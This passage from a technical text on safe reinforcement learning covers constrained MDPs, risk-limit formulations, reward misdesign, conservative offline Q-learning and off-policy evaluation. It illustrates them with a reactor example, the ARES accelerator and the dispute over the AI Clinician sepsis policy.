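The number of successful runs also depends on the threshold. *Learning to Do or Learning While Doing*, an earlier preprint by Kaiser, Eichler and colleagues (2023), counted a run as successful only if the error was below 20 µm. On the real machine, the policy met that threshold in 41 per cent of runs and Bayesian optimisation in 10 per cent.

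In the comparison, Bayesian optimisation had the advantage of 25 more steps per run and an incoming beam that the team had aligned beforehand so that the optimiser would not lose it off the screen. In simulation, the policy could usually recover a lost beam within a few steps, while Bayesian optimisation had to search almost blindly. Its larger jumps between settings also put more strain on equipment, and erratic changes sometimes caused faults in the magnets' power supplies.

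The learned policy took far more preparation than Bayesian optimisation, which needed no fast simulator. The team had to run the six million simulated steps, design the reward, tune the training and choose what to vary in the simulator. Many earlier policies worked well in simulation but sometimes failed completely on the accelerator. Six million trials could never be run on the reactor, so a policy trained this way would depend completely on a good simulator.

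The policy saved about 33 steps in successful runs, which justifies the preparation only if operators repeat the task often. Kaiser and colleagues recommend reinforcement learning for regular tasks on a stable machine, and Bayesian optimisation for new equipment, rare tasks or solutions needed quickly. They also found that the policy consistently reached a similar beam faster than expert operators did.

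Drift produced the largest difference between the methods. In one of the preprint's simulated tests, the incoming beam changed suddenly halfway through an 80-step run. The reinforcement learning policy finished with a mean error of 18 µm, against 16 µm without the change. The error of Bayesian optimisation rose from 73 to 350 µm, because its Gaussian process still included the 40 measurements from before the change. Versions that model time or operating conditions might handle such a change better, but Kaiser and colleagues did not test them.

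This comparison covers one task with five settings, a good simulator and no hard safety limit. An off-target beam wastes some measurement time, whereas an overheated reactor can injure someone. The ranking could easily reverse on a machine that has no fast simulator.

### The case for conventional control and its limits

Neither method was compared with MPC at ARES. In simulation, both beat extremum seeking, a conventional method that oscillates the settings slightly and follows the improvement, which had a median error of 81 µm. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites comparisons of reinforcement learning with MPC in chemical and biological processes, power systems, building energy and autonomous racing. The result depends on how accurate the controller's model is and how long the policy trains, so an engineer would have to repeat the comparison on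 a model of the particular reactor.

The main argument for conventional control is that engineers can sometimes prove how it will behave. Schoellig and colleagues list no built-in guarantees for model-free reinforcement learning. Model predictive control with a suitable learned model can guarantee that the system stays within its limits, either for every disturbance up to a stated size or with a stated probability. A controller tuned by Bayesian optimisation keeps any guarantees its structure provides. These proofs depend on assumptions, though, and if the model has the wrong form, its error estimates can be too small.

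In *At least it's an ethos?*, Benjamin Recht argues that optimal control fails as a general account of how to make decisions. Optimal control, which he describes as the foundation of reinforcement learning, means choosing the actions that minimise a total penalty over time. Only simple problems can be solved exactly, so designers approximate the rest and cannot be sure that they have solved the original problem. With uncertain measurements, the general problem is at best PSPACE-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, and at worst no algorithm can solve it at all.

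Recht sees more value in optimal control as an aid to engineering design. His main example is the linear quadratic regulator, which assumes linear dynamics and a quadratic cost. It has an exact solution, and engineers can adjust a few cost weights instead of dozens of separate gains. It also tolerates some error in the model, but only when the state is known. A classic example by the control theorist John Doyle shows that even a small model error can make the system unstable when the controller has to estimate the state from noisy measurements. This applies to the reactor, whose controller must infer the amount of unreacted material from the temperature.

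Recht argues that robustness comes from engineering expertise and from years of simulation and pilot programmes. His argument therefore counts against reinforcement learning, and also against trusting an MPC design on mathematical grounds alone. But the hardness results describe the worst case over all possible problems, so they do not rule out a good approximate controller for one reactor. Recht grants that nearly optimal solutions to the linear regulator problem are often good. His advice about pilot programmes is sound whichever method the plant uses.

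The strongest objection to conventional control structures is that they cap performance. Stenger and colleagues acknowledge that Bayesian optimisation has this limit too, because it can find a controller's best settings but cannot exceed what that controller can do. A neural network with enough training data often does better, for instance when a robot must grasp objects using camera images, since nobody has a simple formula for that task. Designing a suitable structure also takes expertise.

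The engineer can estimate how much performance is lost to the cap. If the plant has a simulator, a flexible method can search in it for the best temperature profile over the whole batch. A gain of half a percentage point over the best fixed set point would hardly justify using a neural network to control the valve, but a gain of five points would justify at least adding more set points, and perhaps a learned policy.

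### Combining the methods

The engineer can also combine methods, using one for the part that another does badly. Most controllers, including learned ones, have a few settings that someone must choose, and Bayesian optimisation can tune them on the real system. Stenger and colleagues cite hardware studies of this kind of tuning for MPC with a learned model and for approximate MPC, in which a neural network imitates a predictive controller to reduce the computation needed for decisions. Bayesian optimisation can also choose the learning rate and other training settings for reinforcement learning.

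If a policy has too many parameters to search directly, training or simulation can first identify a few hidden coordinates that capture the useful variation among policies. The optimiser then searches only those coordinates on the hardware. A related approach uses simulation results to design the kernel, so that the Gaussian process treats two settings as similar when they make the robot behave similarly. Stenger and colleagues cite one case in which this reduced the search from 50 parameters to two. The saving depends on the simulator, because the few coordinates that looked useful in simulation may exclude a good policy.

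Old data can shorten the search too. At ARES, Kaiser and colleagues gave Bayesian optimisation 100 measurements from an earlier task, and it improved faster the more closely that task resembled the new one. They warn that if the optimiser starts from simulated data that match the real machine poorly, it improves quickly at first and then settles on inferior settings. The remedies are to discard old data or collect more from the real machine.

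For the reactor, it would be sensible to use MPC to control the valve and Bayesian optimisation to choose the set point and the margin $m$. A smaller margin allows hotter batches but leaves less room for errors in the model. If the controller's safety proof requires a margin of at least 3 °C, the optimiser must not try a smaller one, even if the extra heat might raise the yield.

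## How to state a safety requirement as a constraint

So far, the reactor's rule is that its temperature must not exceed 100 °C. An algorithm needs a more exact rule that defines the harm, how much of it is acceptable and the period over which to count it.

The usual framework is the *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. Its standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Besides the reward, each step produces a *cost* $c$, a number that records harm or the breach of a limit. The best policy earns the highest expected total reward among the policies whose expected total cost stays within a budget $b$:

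$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le b$$

$H$ is the number of steps, which is 288 for a batch. Many versions discount later costs as well as later rewards, but in the reactor, overheating late in the batch should count as much as overheating early.

The engineer still has to decide what to count. If $c$ is 1 the first time a batch passes 100 °C and 0 otherwise, the expected total cost is the probability that the batch overheats. If $c$ is 1 for every five-minute reading above 100 °C, a batch that sits at 101 °C for an hour has a total cost of 12, while a brief spike to 160 °C may add only 1. A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own budget, so the engineer does not have to combine every harm into one number.

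### Four kinds of limit

Limiting an average is only one way to state a safety requirement. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven formulations, some of which limit an expected value and others a probability. Two invented policies illustrate the main differences. Let $C$ be the number of degrees by which a batch's peak temperature exceeds 100 °C, counted once at the end of the batch. Under the first policy, one batch in ten peaks at 101 °C. Under the second, one batch in a thousand runs away to 200 °C. All other batches stay below the limit, so both policies have an average excess of 0.1 °C.

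| Requirement | Example | Frequent small overshoot | Rare runaway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget on expected total cost | $\mathbb{E}[C] \le 0.2$ °C | Passes (0.1 °C) | Passes (0.1 °C) |
| Limit on the probability of violation | $P(C>0) \le 0.5\%$ | Fails (10%) | Passes (0.1%) |
| Limit on the average of the worst outcomes | Mean of the worst 1% of batches $\le 5$ °C | Passes (1 °C) | Fails (10 °C) |
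| Limit at every step | Never above 100 °C | Fails | Fails |

A budget on the expected total suits harm that builds up gradually, where only the sum matters. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give fuel and total exposure as examples, and contrast them with operating limits such as the torque on a joint, where staying low for an hour doesn't make it safe to exceed the limit later. The reactor's peak temperature is a limit of the second kind, since 99 cool batches don't protect the vessel during the hundredth. *SteinGate* (2026) notes that a policy can also meet an expected-total budget despite a few catastrophic failures, because a large number of safe runs keeps the average low.

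A *chance constraint* limits the probability of violation. It suits all-or-nothing harm, such as a batch that is ruined when a safety disc bursts at a set pressure. It does not account for how severe a violation is, so the runaway policy satisfies it while the far milder policy does not.

Chance constraints are also harder to compute with. Expected costs add up step by step, but *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) points out that feasibility under a chance constraint depends on the probability of an event in the tail of the distribution. A common shortcut limits the expected number of violating steps, which is never smaller than the probability of at least one violation. Wachi and colleagues call this approximation conservative, and the gap can be large. If 0.4 per cent of batches overheat and each stays hot for 12 readings, the expected number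 of hot readings per batch is 0.048. A limit of 0.005 then rejects the policy, even though it meets the real requirement that at most 0.5 per cent of batches overheat. Counting only the first hot reading of each batch removes the discrepancy, provided the state records whether the batch has already overheated.

The average of the worst outcomes is the *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) describes it as the expected cost in the worst $1-\alpha$ fraction of episodes. A standard formula for it is

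$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{\nu}\left\{\nu + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\nu,\,0)\big]\right\}$$

For the runaway policy with $\alpha = 0.99$, the minimum is at $\nu = 0$, which gives $0.1/0.01 = 10$ °C. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) developed learning algorithms for both CVaR limits and chance constraints.

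CVaR suits harm that varies widely in severity, such as financial loss or physical damage. But it is an average, so milder outcomes dilute the effect of any event rarer than the chosen fraction. The 200 °C runaway contributes only 10 °C here, because nine-tenths of the worst 1 per cent of batches did not overheat. Estimating CVaR also takes a lot of data, because the worst 1 per cent of a year's production is fewer than four batches.

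A limit at every step suits thresholds that the system must never cross, such as the pressure at which a vessel fails. It doesn't prevent harm that accumulates below the threshold, so a policy could weaken the seals by running the reactor at 99.9 °C all day. Some papers limit the *expected* cost at each step, which is much weaker, because some batches can reach 110 °C at a step where the expected temperature is 95 °C.

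A limit that must hold with certainty may be impossible to meet. If disturbances follow a normal distribution, for example, there is always some small probability of an extreme one. Engineers therefore assume that disturbances stay below a stated size and protect against every disturbance within that range. A later section explains how a controller can enforce such a limit one action at a time.

None of the four types is best for every purpose. According to *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), chance constraints need credible probabilities, CVaR needs good estimates of the tail, and protection against every disturbance in a set needs a reason to believe that the set is large enough. Wachi and colleagues add that stricter requirements usually lower the reward. For the reactor, it would be sensible to limit the temperature at every step, under disturbances of a plausible size, and to set a separate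 budget for the seals' total heat exposure.

The requirement should also specify when it applies. Wachi and colleagues distinguish algorithms that aim to be safe after training from those that also guarantee safety during training. The reactor needs a guarantee during training because its training batches are real. The probability in a published guarantee may also differ from the probability that no batch overheats. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, every policy run during learning keeps its expected cost within the budget. Because this limits only the average cost, individual batches can still overheat.

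### Why a penalty in the reward is not equivalent

Instead of setting a constraint, engineers often subtract a fixed penalty $\lambda$ from the reward for each violation, which gives an ordinary Markov decision process that any standard algorithm can handle. A choice between two reactor policies illustrates the drawback. Policy A earns €10,000 per batch and overheats 0.1 per cent of batches. Policy B earns €12,000 per batch and overheats 2 per cent.

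With the penalty, A scores $10 - 0.001\lambda$ and B scores $12 - 0.02\lambda$. The scores are equal when $0.019\lambda = 2$, or $\lambda \approx 105$. B scores higher if $\lambda$ is smaller than this, and A scores higher if it is larger.

Suppose the plant instead limits the expected risk to 0.5 per cent per batch. B breaks this limit, while A uses only a fifth of it. The plant can earn more than A does by choosing between the two policies at random before each batch and following the chosen one to the end. Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, call this a mixed policy. If the plant chooses B with probability $q$, the limit requires

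$$0.001(1-q) + 0.02q \le 0.005, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q \le \frac{0.004}{0.019} \approx 0.21$$

The best mixture therefore uses B in about 21 per cent of batches and earns $10 + 2q$, or about 10.4. No penalty makes this mixture the only best choice. At the break-even penalty, A, B and every mixture of them score about 9.9, so an algorithm that maximises the score could choose B every day.

The same problem arises in general, because any fixed penalty has an optimal policy that never randomises, whereas the best policy in a CMDP may have to. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) shows that even under the mathematically correct penalty, many policies tie, and most of them do not solve the original problem. In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021), Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that a broader class of problems, which includes CMDPs, cannot be expressed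 by a fixed reward on states and actions.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example unrelated to safety. An agent moves between a base and two regions, and must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much as possible at the base. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. The best policy chooses between the two available moves with equal probability, so the agent spends a third of its time in each place. No fixed weights on the three places can ensure that an agent learns this policy. If one place has a slightly higher weight than the others, the agent neglects at least one of the others, and if the weights are equal, every policy scores the same.

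These results apply to a fixed penalty on the ordinary state. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the cost accumulated so far to the state and penalises runs that exceed the budget. With suitable penalties, the new problem is equivalent to one that limits CVaR or the probability of exceeding the budget. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier method by Sootla and colleagues that aims to keep every run within the budget by setting the reward to minus infinity once the remaining budget falls below zero. Another approach, explained in the section on training, repeatedly adjusts the penalty as violations occur.

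Even without randomisation, a limit is easier to maintain than a penalty. With a penalty of 150, the plant uses A. If the product's price then doubles, so that A earns 20 and B earns 24, the plant switches to B under the same penalty, and the risk rises twentyfold without anyone changing a safety setting. Under the 0.5 per cent limit, the best mixture stays the same.

A penalty is the better choice when harm has a real price. If an overheated batch only wasted 50,000 euros of material and cleaning, the penalty should be 50. B would then be worth 11 per batch after losses, against about 10.2 for the mixture, and the limit would cost the plant money for no good reason. The argument for a limit is strongest when the harm is an injury, because people rarely agree on a price for it and compensation doesn't undo it.

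In the two-policy example, the expected-cost constraint achieves what a fixed penalty cannot, but it still permits the dangerous policy, B, in about one batch in five. Each of those batches has a 2 per cent risk of overheating, four times the stated limit, and together they account for about 84 per cent of all overheated batches. A limit on the probability of overheating would permit the same mixture if the engineer calculated that probability before the random choice of policy. To exclude B, the engineer has to apply the 0.5 per cent limit to each policy separately, which leaves only A and lowers earnings from 10.4 to 10.

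Randomisation is also hard to defend after an accident. The blog post itself notes that decisions by lottery create problems of accountability and explanation. The plant could avoid the lottery by running B on every fifth day, with almost the same average risk and profit, but it would still have to explain to the operators why every fifth day is more dangerous.

### How small risks add up

Policy A looks safe for a single batch. Over $n$ independent batches with risk $p$ each, the probability of at least one event is

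$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.001$ and $n = 365$, this comes to about 31 per cent. The other policies do much worse:

| Policy | Risk per batch | Expected overheated batches in a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 0.4 | 31% |
| Mixture | 0.5% | 1.8 | 84% |
| B | 2% | 7.3 | 99.9% |

A company with ten reactors running policy A would have a 97 per cent chance of at least one overheated batch a year.

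Batches may not be independent, since a faulty thermometer could affect a whole week of them. With or without independence, the chance of at least one event is at most the sum of the individual risks, which is 36.5 per cent for A. Wachi and colleagues use the same inequality to relate risks at individual steps to the risk of a whole run.

The engineer can also work backwards from an acceptable annual risk. To keep the chance of any overheating in a year below 1 per cent, the chance per batch must stay below about 0.0027 per cent, or one in 36,500. Divided equally among the 288 valve decisions in a batch, this is roughly one in 10.5 million per decision. A limit such as "0.1 per cent" is therefore ambiguous until someone specifies whether it applies to a decision, a batch or a year. A year without an overheated batch is weak evidence of safety, because the mixture, which is five times as risky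 as A, would still have such a year about 16 per cent of the time.

### When the stated requirement misses the harm

A mathematically sound constraint can still describe the wrong thing. Research on self-driving cars provides an example. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for driving, and studied the reward functions of ten in detail. For nine of these, they could compare the total reward for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with the total reward for a car that stays safely parked.

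Seven of the nine reward functions scored the crash higher than staying parked. This can easily happen when progress earns points. For example, if a 200-metre trip earns one point per metre and a collision deducts 50, a car that crashes halfway scores 50, while a parked car scores zero.

Knox and colleagues then calculated how often a car could crash before each of the nine reward functions scored leaving it parked above driving it. Even the strictest would have scored driving higher at 2,000 times the estimated crash rate of a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17.

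These were research reward functions, and one was for a racing game, so the results do not describe cars on public roads. They show how badly a penalty can misrepresent its designers' intentions when nobody converts it into a rate of harm. One defence of the low penalties is that a learner with a high collision penalty may learn not to drive. Knox and colleagues reply that designers could start from a better policy, or begin with a low penalty and raise it to its true value during training. A designer who states the collision rate as a constraint must at least write down a number that others can compare with human driving. But a parked car also satisfies such a constraint, so the reward must still favour driving over staying parked.

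The same check works for the reactor. A penalty of 106 is just enough to make A beat B, but running a batch that earns 12 would still score better than leaving the reactor idle at any overheating risk up to about 11 per cent. Few plant managers would knowingly accept that risk.

Other requirements fail because they leave out a harm. Knox and colleagues give the example of a driving reward that includes progress but not the passengers' experience, which can lead to violent acceleration. An optimiser does nothing to avoid a harm that is missing from both the reward and the constraints. If the reactor's only limit is on temperature, the policy may wear out the valve with constant large movements or produce a harmful by-product while the violation count stays at zero. The operators and maintenance staff are probably the best people to ask what is missing, because they have seen how the plant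 fails.

Often the engineer can measure only a proxy for the harm. California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report how often the automated system disengages or a safety driver takes over, which gives a figure for miles per disengagement. Knox and colleagues note that this figure does not account for how difficult the driving was or how serious the avoided outcome would have been. If safety drivers intervene less often, the figure improves, but collisions may increase because many interventions prevent them. The reactor's thermometer is also a proxy, because it measures only one point in the vessel. A policy that keeps that point below 100 °C may leave a hotter spot elsewhere. Optimisation makes this problem worse than ordinary measurement error, because the algorithm may find operating conditions in which the reading stays low while the harm grows.

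A plant's operators can also set limits that no policy can meet together. The reactor might have to stay below 100 °C, stay above 92 °C to prevent a by-product from forming, and use no more than a fixed amount of coolant. Each limit may be achievable alone, but meeting all three may be impossible in summer, when the coolant is warm. For a single expected-cost limit, checking this is straightforward in principle, by finding the policy with the lowest expected cost, ignoring the reward, and comparing that cost with the limit. The blog post shows that the check can become intractable when there are several limits with different discount factors, or when the policy must not randomise. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' theoretical guarantee also assumes that some policy meets all the limits with a margin. The operators should decide in advance which limits can be relaxed and which require a shutdown,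 because otherwise the training algorithm's settings will determine this in practice.

People may also disagree about the budget. Knox and colleagues list passengers, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians and nearby residents among those with a stake in how a car drives, and they found no research on how to measure whether a scoring function fits their interests. At the reactor, the mixture earns the owner about 150,000 euros a year more than A does, but the workers near the vessel face five times as many overheated batches, and no algorithm can determine whether that is fair.

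The people at risk should therefore have a say in the budget and how it is divided. A limit of 0.5 per cent on the annual average would let the plant run B every Saturday and on 24 Sundays, putting most of the risk on the weekend crew. A separate limit for each shift would prevent this.

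## Learning from records and simulators before acting

The engineer needs a policy that respects the limit on overheating, but any batch used to search for one may overheat. Logs of past operation and a simulator both provide experience without putting new batches at risk. Ten years of logs would hold 3,650 batches and just over a million valve decisions. *Offline reinforcement learning* learns a policy from recorded decisions like these, without new trials.

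### Why the learner overvalues rare actions

Q-learning can run on a log unchanged, since it needs only the state, action, reward and next state. The problem is the term $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ in its update, which covers every valve position, including those no operator ever used in state $s'$. The estimates for those positions are extrapolated from other data.

Taking a maximum favours estimates that are too high. Suppose ten valve positions would all lead to a yield of 70, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 77.7. The update passes this inflated figure back through earlier decisions, so the policy may come to prefer actions because nobody has tested them. On the real reactor, the learner would try the valve position, get a yield of 70 and correct its estimate. Kumar, Zhou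 and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that an offline learner cannot do this.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, trained policies on the records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of these patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so aggressive treatment had a low estimated value. The records contained no very sick patients who went untreated, so there was no data to correct the estimated value of not treating them.

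The reactor's logs have a similar gap. Operators open the valve wide when the temperature approaches 100 °C, so no recorded batch shows what happens at 97 °C with the valve nearly closed.

### Conservative Q-learning

One remedy is to lower the estimates for actions that the policy favours but the records rarely contain. Conservative Q-learning does this by adding a penalty to the usual error term:

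$$\min_Q\ \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\hat\pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

Here $D$ is the log, $\hat\pi_\beta$ is how often operators chose each action, and $\mu$ is the policy under evaluation. The target $y$ is the recorded reward plus the previous estimate of the value of future rewards. The first term lowers the values of actions that $\mu$ would take, the second raises the values of actions that the operators took, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of both.

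If the learner stores a separate value for each state and action, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Q(s,a)=y-\alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right)$$

Suppose that at 85 °C the operators set the valve to 40 per cent in 95 of 100 recorded decisions, with an average target of 70. In the other five they set it to 20 per cent, with an average target of 78, perhaps because those batches had unusually good raw material. A policy that always chooses 20 per cent has a ratio of 1/0.05, or 20, so with $\alpha=0.5$ its estimated value falls by 9.5 points to 68.5. A policy that always chooses 40 per cent loses only 0.03 points, so the learner stays with 40 per cent. With $\alpha$ below about 0.42, it would switch to 20 per cent.

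Kumar and colleagues prove that if $\alpha$ is large enough, the policy's estimated value is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. The required $\alpha$ shrinks as data accumulate. The proof assumes that the records contain every action the policy might take, because otherwise the ratio is infinite. On standard benchmarks, the method often achieved two to five times the final return of earlier offline methods.

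Conservative estimates can be too pessimistic. If 20 per cent really does yield 78, the conservative plant gives up eight points, and it cannot tell from its logs alone whether this is the case. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) reduces the excess pessimism by using the recorded rewards over several steps at a time, which brings the estimates closer to the value of the policy that produced the data. The paper reports better results than one-step methods on simulated benchmarks.

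The engineer also needs a cautious estimate of the overheating risk. Unlike the yield estimate, it must err on the high side, so the penalty must be added rather than subtracted.

### Estimating a policy's value from old decisions

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how a new policy would perform from data collected under a different one. The classic method, importance weighting, gives more weight to records that resemble what the new policy would have done. For $N$ records with returns $G_i$,

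$$\hat V=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,G_i,\qquad w_i=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi_e$ is the new policy and $\pi_b$ the old one. With enough data the average is correct, provided that the old probabilities are right and the state includes everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome.

The amount of data needed can be enormous. Suppose clinicians choose each of two treatments half the time, and a fixed policy specifies one treatment at each of ten decisions. A record matches the policy at every step with probability $(1/2)^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024. Of 10,000 patients, about ten match completely and have a weight of 1,024 each, while the rest have a weight of zero.

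If 13 patients match and 11 of them survive, the formula estimates a survival rate of $11 \times 1{,}024/10{,}000$, or 113 per cent. *Weighted* importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of $N$, which gives 11 out of 13, or 85 per cent. This keeps the estimate from exceeding 100 per cent but introduces some bias, and it still uses the outcomes of only 13 patients. With 288 valve decisions and only two positions, no feasible number of batches would produce a single match.

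A policy close to current practice is much easier to evaluate. If clinicians already choose the policy's treatment 90 per cent of the time, about 3,490 of the 10,000 patients will have been treated as the policy recommends at all ten decisions.

Model-based evaluation avoids the weights by estimating transition probabilities and rewards from the records, then simulating the new policy. Its estimates vary much less from sample to sample, but any error in the model carries over into them. In Gottesman and colleagues' experiment, survival earned 100 points and death −100, and each four-hour delay reduced the value by 5 per cent. The model-based estimate for the learned policy was around 70, although a policy under which nobody died would have scored only about 50 at the average length of stay.

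A *doubly robust* estimate starts from the model's prediction and uses the weighted records to correct it. Working backwards from the last decision,

$$D_t=\hat V(s_t)+\rho_t\left(r_t+\gamma D_{t+1}-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\right)$$

where $\rho_t$ is the ratio of the two policies' probabilities at that step, and $\hat Q$ and $\hat V$ come from the model. Suppose operators choose between two set points by tossing a coin, and the model predicts a yield of 75 at the higher one. If 50 of 100 batches used it and averaged 72, each has a weight of 2, and the correction brings the estimate down to 72. The method gets its name because either an accurate model or accurate action probabilities are enough to remove the bias. Over ten decisions, however, the correction again depends on about ten patients, so an optimistic model stays largely uncorrected.

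Gottesman and colleagues found this on sepsis records from MIMIC-III, a public database of patients at a Boston hospital. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had a weight above zero under the learned policy. Their recorded stays were also unusually short, at 3.7 four-hour intervals against an average of 13. A weighted doubly robust estimate favoured the learned policy over the physicians' policy, but the advantage disappeared under weighted importance sampling without a model. Under that second method, never treating anyone appeared to be the best policy.

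None of these estimators removes *confounding*, which arises when something missing from the records influenced both the decision and the outcome. Suppose operators cool strongly whenever they see foam, foaming batches yield less, and the log doesn't record foam. Strong cooling will then look harmful in the log. No statistic computed from the records can prove that they include every such influence, so only people who know the process can judge whether one is missing.

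### The AI Clinician and the dispute over it

These problems arose together in a widely discussed attempt to learn how to treat sepsis. Doctors use intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure, but disagree about the doses. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, trained a policy to recommend doses of both.

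"The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care" used 17,083 admissions from the MIMIC-III database to learn doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors. The researchers divided each admission into four-hour steps and used a clustering algorithm to assign each step to one of 750 patient states, based on the patient's measurements. Five dose levels for each treatment gave 25 possible actions. The reward was 100 points if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if the patient died. The researchers estimated the transition probabilities by counting, computed the best policy for the resulting model, and repeated these steps to produce 500 candidate policies. They used weighted importance sampling to estimate each policy's value and chose the one with the highest 95 per cent lower confidence bound. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions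 to 128 intensive-care units elsewhere in the United States.

In those units, the median estimated value was 84.5 for the learned policy and 56.9 for the clinicians. Patients whose actual doses matched the recommendations had the lowest mortality. The policy recommended less fluid than the clinicians gave, and would have had patients on vasopressors 30 per cent of the time instead of 17 per cent.

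The size of this gain is a reason to doubt it. With the study's discount factor of 0.99 and an episode of about 14 steps, a value of 56.9 corresponds to a death rate of roughly 17 per cent, close to the 16.4 per cent recorded in those hospitals. A value of 84.5 corresponds to between 1 and 2 per cent. The conversion is rough because stays vary in length, but such a drop would mean preventing about nine in ten hospital deaths from sepsis, which changes to fluids and vasopressors are unlikely to do.

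Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed in the published figures that a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the clinicians for most of the 500 models. They argued that importance weighting ignores patients whose treatment differed from the policy's, so a policy can avoid a bad score by departing from normal practice in the hardest cases. Since sicker patients receive more drugs, the algorithm may also learn to associate the drugs with death.

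They also objected to the four-hour steps. A patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover on vasopressors within one step, so the step is recorded as normal pressure with a high dose. In their reconstruction of the method, the policy recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied that the system was a proof of concept and nowhere near ready to recommend doses directly. They said the no-drug policy's score was misleading because the method evaluates that policy only on the healthiest patients. They argued that the learned policy could not be benefiting from the same bias, because it gave more vasopressors than the clinicians did. They conceded that four-hour steps are coarse, but defended long-term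 survival as the reward because trials have shown that improving short-term measures such as blood pressure can worsen survival.

Their reply is strong on the reconstruction. Jeter and colleagues had used one-hour steps and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments, so one patient's chart from that model is little evidence about the original model. The reply is weaker on evaluation. It shows that the learned policy differs from giving no drugs, but it also accepts that the estimator can rank a policy above the clinicians because of which patients remain in the calculation. Another policy could benefit from a different selection of patients.

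The team had tried to keep more patients in the calculation by assuming that the learned policy takes its preferred action 99 per cent of the time and spreads the remaining 1 per cent over the other 24 actions. This helps very little, because one disagreement with the clinicians still divides the numerator of a patient's weight by about 2,400.

The team had a stronger answer to the concern about rare actions. They had excluded transitions seen fewer than five times, and in 513 of the 750 states clinicians had chosen the recommended action more than 5 per cent of the time. That rules out treatments nobody has tried, but an action chosen one time in 20 may still reflect an unusual patient. The reply also reports that 2.5 million simulated patient histories reproduced the actual death rate (22.47 against 22.5 per cent). Those simulations followed the clinicians' policy, so they test the model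 only where it has the most data.

The finding that mortality was lowest when actual doses matched the recommended ones is not good evidence for the learned policy either. Gottesman and colleagues, who included Komorowski and two of his co-authors, had already plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses. A random policy and a no-treatment policy produced the same U-shaped curve as the learned one. Most recommended doses were small, so a large gap usually meant that the patient had received a large dose and was therefore very sick.

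In an earlier experiment with 100 clusters, changing only the random starting point of the clustering meant that the recommended treatments agreed just 26 per cent of the time. That experiment used fewer states than the AI Clinician, so the figure may not apply to it, but a doctor would want to know how often the 500 candidates disagreed about the same patient.

Both sides agreed that the system needed prospective testing, which means using the policy on new patients and recording what happens. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) examined how clinicians responded to the AI Clinician's recommendations, but they were shown historical patients, so the study could not measure any effect on survival.

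### Clinical studies from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies of learned treatment policies still rely mostly on past records. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) trained policies on 44,894 stroke patients from 20 South Korean hospitals. The policies chose among six drug strategies in the acute phase and again at discharge, and the reward was based mainly on disability after three months. The main evaluation method was *fitted Q-evaluation*, which learns the value function of a fixed policy from the records by repeatedly applying the Bellman equation. This method avoids long products of weights but relies on the value function being a good fit.

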